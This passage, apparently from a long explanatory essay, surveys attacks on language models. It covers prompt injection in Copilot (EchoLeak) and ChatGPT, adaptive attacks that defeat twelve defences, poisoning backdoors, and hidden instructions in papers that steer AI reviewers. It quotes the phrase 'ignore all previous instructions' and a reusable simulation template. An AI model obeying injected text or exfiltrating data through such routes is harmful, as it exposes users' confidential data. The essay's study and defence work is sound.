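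An analyst would help only if the product referred cases to one in time. In Go, a moderately skilled person could have taken over before the capture and saved the ring. The phishing detector described earlier refers a page to a human when its score is uncertain. KataGo was more than 99% confident for most of the games it lost, so a similar rule would usually have brought in a person too late.

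## Language models that read text from strangers

KataGo's opponents had to discover which legal moves confused it, whereas someone attacking a language model can often start by writing down what they want it to do. Language models are neural networks trained to continue text, and companies now use them in assistants that read email, web pages and documents for users, including some written by strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material that the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attack is "indirect" when the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes something it will later read.

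### One stream of text

Software first splits everything the model will read into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page become one long sequence. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid d, u, r) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid d, u, r, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

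Here d is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request, r is the text retrieved from elsewhere, y is the reply, and θ stands for the numbers set in training. The attacker writes part of r. The calculation handles d, u and r in the same way, and nothing in it gives d more authority.

Developers mark where each part of the input begins and ends. They also train models on examples in which the right response is to obey the user and ignore commands in the retrieved text. But the model learns what the marks mean and which sentences to obey from those examples, so unfamiliar wording can still lead it to follow commands in the retrieved text.

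In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it only predicts the next token.

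Ignoring every command in retrieved text wouldn't work, because people ask assistants to answer the questions in an email or follow the set-up steps on a web page. Whether an assistant should follow a command depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

The attacker also has a lot of freedom, because injected text only has to reach the model and work on it, whereas malware must still run after its author alters it. An attacker can hide the text from human readers, as spammers do with innocent words. The main handicap is that someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see the reply, so they can't easily tell why an attack failed.

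### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's email and files. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack from the attacker's email to the stolen data.

The attacker sends an employee an email that contains only text. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient, and Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier missed it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If it picks the attacker's email, the prompt contains both the attacker's words and the company's confidential documents.

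Copilot then follows the email's instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its reply. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links from replies, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee's program tries to load the image without the employee clicking anything, which sends out the address and the secret inside it. A browser rule should have blocked images from unapproved sites. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the researchers used it to pass the data on.

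Only the classifier tried to recognise the attack. The link remover and the browser rule limited what a reply could do, whatever had caused it. Programmers can close a gap in a link remover exactly, which nobody can do for a model's tendency to follow well-worded text.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published the attack on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that the researchers extracted data from a real product rather than only changing its replies. But there is no evidence of harm, since Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer and the only known attackers were researchers.

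A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the tool search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own machines. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

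### Twelve defences under attack

Many researchers have tried to make the model itself, or a filter around it, resist injected text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

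Some defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, screen the text with a separate classifier, or run a secret test. One such test, MELON, runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise the outside text. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused that action.

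Nasr and colleagues automated much of the work. One language model proposed a piece of injected text, another graded the result from 1 to 10, and the most promising attempts guided the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025:

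| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
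| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so a test using only that attack would have made their protection look complete. PIGuard also did best against the search, but with it in place the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show even more clearly that fixed tests can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios after a median of 58 queries. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%.

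The search succeeded against MELON on another model 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When Nasr and colleagues added that information, the search produced text that had a different effect when the model was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the crowd, because only one of many people had to succeed. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best had a 75% success rate.

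These tests measured whether a defence can fail, and Nasr and colleagues explicitly did not study how hard it was to break. Their attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. Contestants watched the assistant's actions as they happened, and the search received a filter's confidence score as well as its decision.

Some of the contest results suggest that a defence can fail and still make attacks much harder. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4%, or one in 250. But with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. An attacker who needs 250 attempts and can't see the replies may give up or get caught, so the Gemini result could matter in practice even though MELON offers no guarantee.

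### A quarter of a million attempts

The security company Gray Swan, with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, ran a larger contest that measured how often individual attempts work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested.

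Each contestant wrote a passage in an email, file, web page or similar source that the model would read during a task. The goal might be to make an assistant mark an urgent email as read or a coding tool insert a security hole. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the model's final answer to the user.

Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. I am more cautious, because the average includes many attempts by inexperienced people, and a specialist could do better. Most of the models also ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering, which may have changed the results.

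Contestants beat every model at least some of the time, including Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who manages to beat a strong model may therefore be able to attack weaker ones with little extra work.

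Attackers can also reuse text between tasks. In one template, they told the model that it was in a simulation controlled by the injected text. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and across nine models.

More capable models were not clearly safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The developer's training seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

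### What the newest figures measure

Developers have reported large improvements since those contests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The older figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, attacks succeed about one-eighteenth as often as before.

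However, OpenAI obtained this figure from tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had also used to train Astra, so the test attacks were similar to ones Astra had trained against. KataGo also learned to beat the attackers used in its training, but newly trained attackers still beat it. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol may be real, but a test with an attacker Astra hadn't trained against would better show how far it extends.

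Anthropic's results come with numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a Gray Swan test for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6. Here are the main figures together:

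| Model | Conditions | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
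| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | 0.21% |

The number of attempts matters a great deal because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The calculation overestimates success when some scenarios are much harder than others, because repeated attempts keep failing in the hard ones. Real attackers may also learn from their failures, which would raise their success rate.

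An attacker can instead target many victims once each. If someone sent one injection to each of 1,000 assistants and 0.21% worked, about two would succeed. That might be enough for a thief who wants anyone's password but useless to one who needs a particular company's files.

How well a model resists injection depends on the test conditions as well as the number of attempts, so no single number describes it. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks got through within 200 attempts. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of single attempts in the Gray Swan test, but VentureBeat reports a failure rate of 7.03% in a coding test with an adaptive attacker, or 2.09% with safeguards.

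Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers would try, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also look for scenarios that the testers left out.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train language models on huge numbers of public web pages, so strangers' text can reach a model before anyone uses it. An attacker could publish pages designed to plant a backdoor and wait for a developer to collect them.

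In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many pages this might take. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the models' internal numbers). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

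About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poison was a much smaller share of its training data, about 0.00016%. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, as in the SpamBayes experiment, where the poison made up 1% of the training mail. If a fixed number of documents is enough, collecting more clean data protects a model much less than that assumption implies.

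But gibberish is an unusually easy behaviour to plant. The model only has to learn to produce nonsense after one phrase, and almost any nonsense counts as success. To write subtly insecure code, it would have to depart from what is secure in each new program without anyone noticing. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach that, and Anthropic has said it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour or for larger models.

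In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a more harmful behaviour, in which a trigger made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the researchers added those examples during fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training on selected data. A stranger with a website would find it much harder to get text into that data. Commercial models also go through further training after they learn from the web, which could weaken a planted response.

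A backdoor that produces gibberish could still be a nuisance. For example, someone could put the trigger on a web page to stop assistants from summarising it. For this to work, the attacker's poisoned pages would have to get past the developer's filtering, and the attacker would then have to wait, possibly for years, for a product trained on them.

### Limiting what the text can cause

Neither training nor filtering has given a guarantee, so some designers assume that injected text will sometimes work and restrict what it can do. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion that when a model reads something written by another party, its permissions should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't let an unknown sender search its files, so an assistant shouldn't search them while reading that sender's email.

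This rule would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also block some legitimate requests. For example, an employee might ask Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's internal budget. Copilot would need to read the stranger's text and the confidential file together, which the rule forbids. The Record reports an acknowledgement that the approach would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

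*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), describes CaMeL, a system meant to preserve more usefulness. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from the outside text but cannot send emails, make payments or use any other tool.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to pay the invoice in Anna's latest email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, uses the reading model to extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction is not carried out, because the program has no step that forwards email. Ordinary software runs the program, so no text in the email can add such a step.

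The attacker could still change the account number that the reading model extracts. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before acting. A policy might require the user's approval for any payment to an account number that came from an email. Somebody has to write these policies, and users may start approving requests without reading them if the system asks too often.

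CaMeL also cannot guarantee that a summary is correct. If an email causes the reading model to describe a bad offer as a good one, the program can run as planned and still give the user a false answer. CaMeL protects the program's actions much better than the accuracy of its answers, and the user may act on those answers.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs of this kind, because injected text cannot change a plan that was finished before the model read it, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

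The loss is greatest when the plan has to depend on the text. If a user says "do whatever my manager asks in this email", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email, or at least trusting instructions taken from it. Researching an unfamiliar subject online poses the same difficulty, since each page suggests where to look next. An assistant that people want to leave working alone may therefore lose more than the seven points measured on AgentDojo.

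Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information flow control to "deterministically prevent" indirect injection. In information flow control, software labels data and enforces rules about where data with each label may go. A rule could stop confidential text from entering a web address even if the model followed the injected instructions.

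### Whether anyone can solve it

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair one, but he argues that they cannot completely repair a language model, so organisations should reduce the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it could do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place to use a language model.

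OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS described as still a meaningful risk.

These positions are compatible with Microsoft's claim for FIDES. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that a model will always ignore a stranger's instructions, but designers can guarantee that certain actions won't follow when it obeys them. To do so, they must specify those actions correctly, and the software enforcing the rules must have no gaps like the two that EchoLeak got through.

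The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. At a risk of 0.21% per attempt, someone who uses an assistant to summarise newsletters may sensibly decide not to worry. A bank that lets an assistant move money after reading customers' emails would give attackers a reason to keep trying, and each attempt might cost them almost nothing.

David C also advises organisations to log what their assistants do and investigate failed actions, since attackers will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. This is sensible advice, and the median of 13 to 46 queries in the Gemini tests supports it. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant may test different wordings on their own account and send the victim only one that works, in which case the victim's logs would not show the failed attempts.

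## Language models as graders

People now use language models to grade research papers and reports of software flaws, whose authors usually gain from a particular result. The model returns only a mark, a rank or a severity rating. Restricting its tools gives little protection, because the author wants to change that result. Restricting tools helps more with an assistant that reads a stranger's email, because that assistant does damage mainly through its next action, such as sending out a file.

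### Instructions hidden in research papers

Conference organisers decide which papers to accept partly from reviews by other researchers. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and hand in what it writes. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

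*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such papers, which Lin found by searching the archive for typical phrases on 7 July 2025. Their authors had hidden the instructions in white text or in letters too small for a person to notice. The text in ten papers told the model to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin calls the count a lower bound, since authors could include the text in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

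Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. According to The Decoder (2025), Waseda University in Japan made this defense, while a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn. Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a different paper.

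The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that month that hiding an instruction to obtain a good review is scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models, but its *Publication Ethics* compares an author who hides such an instruction to someone who tries to bribe a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept bribes. The organisers found a handful of cases among the papers they had accepted for 2025. They let the acceptances stand because the conference was about to start, but reported the authors to its board.

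Reviewers might have liked those papers anyway, so the acceptances don't show that the instructions worked. The organisers produced better evidence a year later. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid an instruction in every submitted file, telling any model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and someone checked each case by hand. ICML rejected 497 submissions from those reviewers.

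Hidden text had therefore changed the reviews that real reviewers submitted. But the instruction asked only for two harmless phrases, and a model that inserts a phrase might still not raise a score when instructed to. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total. At that rate, a paper with four reviewers would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one such review. The true rate is probably higher, because ICML checked only reviewers who had agreed not to use models, and the method misses anyone who rewrote the model's text. Even so, an author would risk a misconduct finding for a modest chance of swaying one review out of four.

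### How far an instruction moves the mark

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Two sentences that praised the paper and asked for high scores raised the share of papers that GPT-5-mini rated "borderline accept" or better from 54% to 100%. Two sentences with the opposite message lowered that share to zero.

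Many of the models already rated papers so favourably that the attack could do little to raise their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 94% of the papers a favourable rating without any added text, whereas 43% of the human ratings were favourable. Three models barely reacted to the added sentences, but at least 56% of their ratings were invalid, mostly because the scores weren't on the scale. These models probably resisted the attack because they were bad at following instructions of any kind.

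Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a larger comparison with 12 models and 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They used an altered font, so that a person would see a harmless notice where software read a command to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review. The table covers papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, and gives the share that rose to 8 or more:

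| Model reviewer | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The results for GPT-5-mini seem to conflict with Keuper's. The higher bar of 8 explains only part of the gap, because Li, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's score rose at all for just 10% to 20% of these papers. Keuper put the sentences before the paper in the user's message, where a model could reasonably take them for the reviewer's own request. The wording also differed. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a well-known phrase that developers can train models to resist, while a remark that the paper is very good looks less like an attack. The low figures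 for the newer OpenAI models therefore show resistance to one blunt command in one position. An adaptive attack might do better, as the search by Nasr and colleagues did against GPT-5 Mini.

These percentages can also make an author's gain look larger than it is. Without the hidden command, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. If the papers already at 8 or above stayed there, the command raised the share of papers scoring 8 or above from about 87% to 95%. In an earlier experiment on 1,441 papers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that an injected instruction raised the average rating by only about 0.35, to 7.21, though some papers may have gained more.

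Lin found that hidden commands had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments. A more dependable defence is to read the page as an image. In Keuper's tests, tools that extracted the text of a PDF picked up white and tiny letters, but tools that recognised text from an image missed them, as a person would. Lin suggests that journals compare the two versions and investigate any difference. This check doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording, but it can't stop an author who persuades the model with visible text.

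### Persuasion without instructions

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed only how papers presented their work. Their system could rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion, but not the experiments, figures, proofs or results. For up to eight rounds, it read a model's reviews, revised the paper, asked for new reviews and kept the best version. Across three model reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Stressing a paper's strengths worked better than answering criticisms, which often backfired.

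Some of that gain may be luck. Reviews of the same paper vary, and a system that keeps the highest-scoring version will sometimes keep one that happened to get generous reviews. Fresh reviews of the final versions would show how much of the gain remains.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, found much smaller effects when they rewrote papers without keeping only the highest-scoring versions. They made 4,080 altered versions of 120 papers, most with one aspect of the writing changed, and had five models review them. Changes they expected to help, such as bolder claims of novelty, raised the overall mark by 0.16 on average. Putting more emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results helped most, adding as much as 0.93 with one combination of rewriting model, reviewer and prompt. It also changed the probability of a "weak accept" by 13 percentage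 points on average, which could matter to a borderline paper.

In these tests, rewriting with feedback from a model reviewer did not consistently beat a second rewrite without feedback. This is a reason to doubt that Yang and colleagues' feedback loop explains the whole difference between the two studies. Asking the reviewers to be strict lowered their marks by 1.36 on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

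Human reviewers also respond to good writing, and clarity deserves some credit, but style should not count as evidence. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six model reviewers and found that confident wording raised the marks all six gave for soundness, significance and evidence, though such wording does not make an experiment stronger.

An author could also deceive a model reviewer by inventing an experiment. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates, and often recommended papers while questioning their integrity. The most accurate of six detection set-ups was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model reviewers also miss honest mistakes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave four review systems papers that their authors had later withdrawn. Even under lenient marking, the best system raised a concern similar to the authors'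 stated reason in only 26% of cases.

Some automatic benchmarks use a language model to judge other models' answers, and developers gain from a high score. At ICLR 2025, Zheng and colleagues showed that a program giving the same uninformative answer to every question could win on such benchmarks. Since the answer wasn't useful, it must have won by exploiting the judge. The experiments on peer review don't settle whether newer judges are still vulnerable, because the manuscripts all had some relevant content. A retest would need to give current judges a single answer to every question, designed specifically to fool them.

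### Severity scores from a description

Software flaws also get marks, in the form of CVSS severity scores from 0 to 10. Since the National Vulnerability Database stopped scoring most new flaws in April 2026, there has been more reason to let models do it. The model reads the written description and chooses a value for each of eight measures, and a fixed formula turns those choices into a score. Four of the measures describe how easily someone could exploit the flaw:

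$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

AV is the attack vector (for example, over a network or by touching the machine), AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether a user must do something for the attack to work. Each option for these measures has a fixed number, such as 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges. Three more measures cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a final one covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

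A single choice can change a flaw's severity rating. Suppose a flaw is easy to exploit over a network, needs no action from a user and does the maximum damage within one component. It scores 9.8 ("critical") if the attacker needs no privileges, but 7.2 ("high") if the attacker needs an administrator's. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, note that service agreements can require vendors to deal with critical flaws within a short period, such as 15 days. Leaving out one sentence about the administrator's account could therefore change the vendor's deadline.

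Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested six general-purpose models on more than 31,000 CVEs, using only the descriptions. GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares it with a rule that always picks the most common value:

| Measure | GPT-5 correct | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
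| Integrity impact | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope (whether damage spreads) | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality impact | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability impact | 68.0% | 39.7% |

The high figure for attack complexity shows almost no skill, since the simple rule does nearly as well. The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six got the availability impact wrong for 28.7% of the flaws, so taking a vote among several models would not catch those errors.

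It is less clear how much these errors depend on wording. Accuracy had no meaningful correlation with a description's length, the number of products and organisations it named, or a measure of its information content. Jafarikhah and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its mistakes. Its responses attributed them to assuming a simple attack that needs no privileges when a description lacked details or used vague phrases such as "arguments can be provided". This is weak evidence that wording caused the mistakes, because a model's explanation of its own error may not give the real cause.

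In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) give another reason to suspect that omissions raise scores. They trained a small model on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It put 69.9% in the right severity band but labelled 7,568 flaws critical, compared with 4,800 in the official data. In two examples of overrating, the descriptions were short and did not clearly explain the conditions that had lowered the official score. If this pattern holds generally, someone may be able to raise a score just by leaving out the limiting conditions, without writing anything false, while lowering a score would require adding or inventing such conditions.

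A researcher who reports a flaw may overstate its severity to gain credit or a reward, and a software maker may understate it to make its product look safer. Pan and colleagues built a system that scores flaws from the original report and shows an analyst the passages behind each choice. These passages help the analyst check the model's reading of the report, but not whether the report is accurate. The system also looks up information about the affected software, and an outside reporter is less likely to control that information.

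### Counted features and whole texts

An outsider could directly change only a few of the features in version 3 of EPSS, but whoever writes a paper or a flaw report supplies nearly everything the grader reads. The writer can choose which facts to include, how confidently to state them and where to put them, and every sentence can affect the result.

The text being graded can both argue for the work and instruct the model. A filter may be able to remove a sentence that tells the model to give a high mark, but it can't remove every sentence that makes the work look good, because a fair grade depends on them. The monotonic malware detectors kept attackers from lowering a score by adding material, but no similar rule suits a grader of papers, since a new paragraph may rightly raise or lower the mark.

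An adversary who writes text to sway a grader faces limits that one who fakes counted signals doesn't. The text must often convince a human reader too, and that reader can check its specific claims. A grader is safer when some of its evidence comes from outside the text, such as from a test that runs the supplied exploit code. The JFrog researchers exposed invented SQLite flaws by running such code, however convincing the advisories sounded.

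Slanted text can also enter the inputs of a model that counts features. Many features in version 3 of EPSS came from CVE descriptions and severity measures. Someone whose report becomes the official description might influence far more of the model's inputs than Ikar could, although the effect on the final score is unknown.

### A test with paired descriptions

Jafarikhah and colleagues, Dixit and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues measured accuracy on existing text, so their results don't show how much a dishonest author could change a severity score. A direct test would compare the scores given to honest and slanted descriptions of the same flaw.

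The researchers would start with flaws that experts had reproduced, so that the correct severity was not in dispute. The flaws should be newer than the models' training data, and the descriptions should omit the CVE identifiers. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models given an identifier recalled the published score instead of working it out. For each flaw, one writer would produce an honest description, a second would reword it honestly, and a third would slant it. The second version is needed because a score may change with any rewording. The main results would be

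$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(s_i)-f(h_i)\big], \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(f(s_i)) \neq d(f(h_i))\big]$$

Here n is the number of flaws, hᵢ and sᵢ are the honest and slanted descriptions of flaw i, and f is the severity score the model produces. The function d turns a score into a patching decision, such as "fix within 15 days" for 9.0 or more. Δ is the average change in the score, and C is the share of flaws for which the decision changes. Repeating the calculations with the honest rewording in place of sᵢ would measure how much change occurs without slant. If slanting changed 12% of decisions and honest rewording changed 5%, the slant would have added about 7 percentage points.

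The test should report slants that raise scores separately from slants that lower them, because the two would cancel out in Δ. It should also separate descriptions that are true but selective, those that make false claims, and those that contain hidden instructions, since each calls for a different defence. Some writers should work without seeing any scores, as a stranger would, while others revise their text after each score. The second group would show whether a low success rate reflects a robust model or only the writers' lack of practice.

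A few hundred flaws would be enough to detect a large effect but could miss a small one. If none of 300 slanted descriptions changed a decision, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which a company with thousands of open flaws might notice. Because real security teams look at more than a severity score, analysts in a final stage would choose what to patch without knowing which descriptions were slanted. Some would see the description and the model's score, and others only the description. Comparing the two groups would show whether the score made a misleading description more persuasive.

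## When evidence about one system applies to another

Ikar introduced his experiment on EPSS by comparing it with attacks on image recognition, which he called well documented. If the comparison is sound, more than a decade of research on altered pictures should help security teams judge how far to rely on a vulnerability score. When someone cites a result about one learned model as a warning about another, its relevance depends on what the attacker can change in each system, how much effort or money the change requires, and why the model errs.

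### The eight cases compared

| Case | What the attacker controls | Cost of a change | What must stay intact | Feedback | Direction that pays | Decision that follows | When the truth emerges | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS scores | Posts and GitHub repositories | Minutes, with free accounts | Nothing | A public score each day | Usually down; up to waste defenders' time | Patch now or later | Within 30 days, if sensors detect an attack | Output may have moved |
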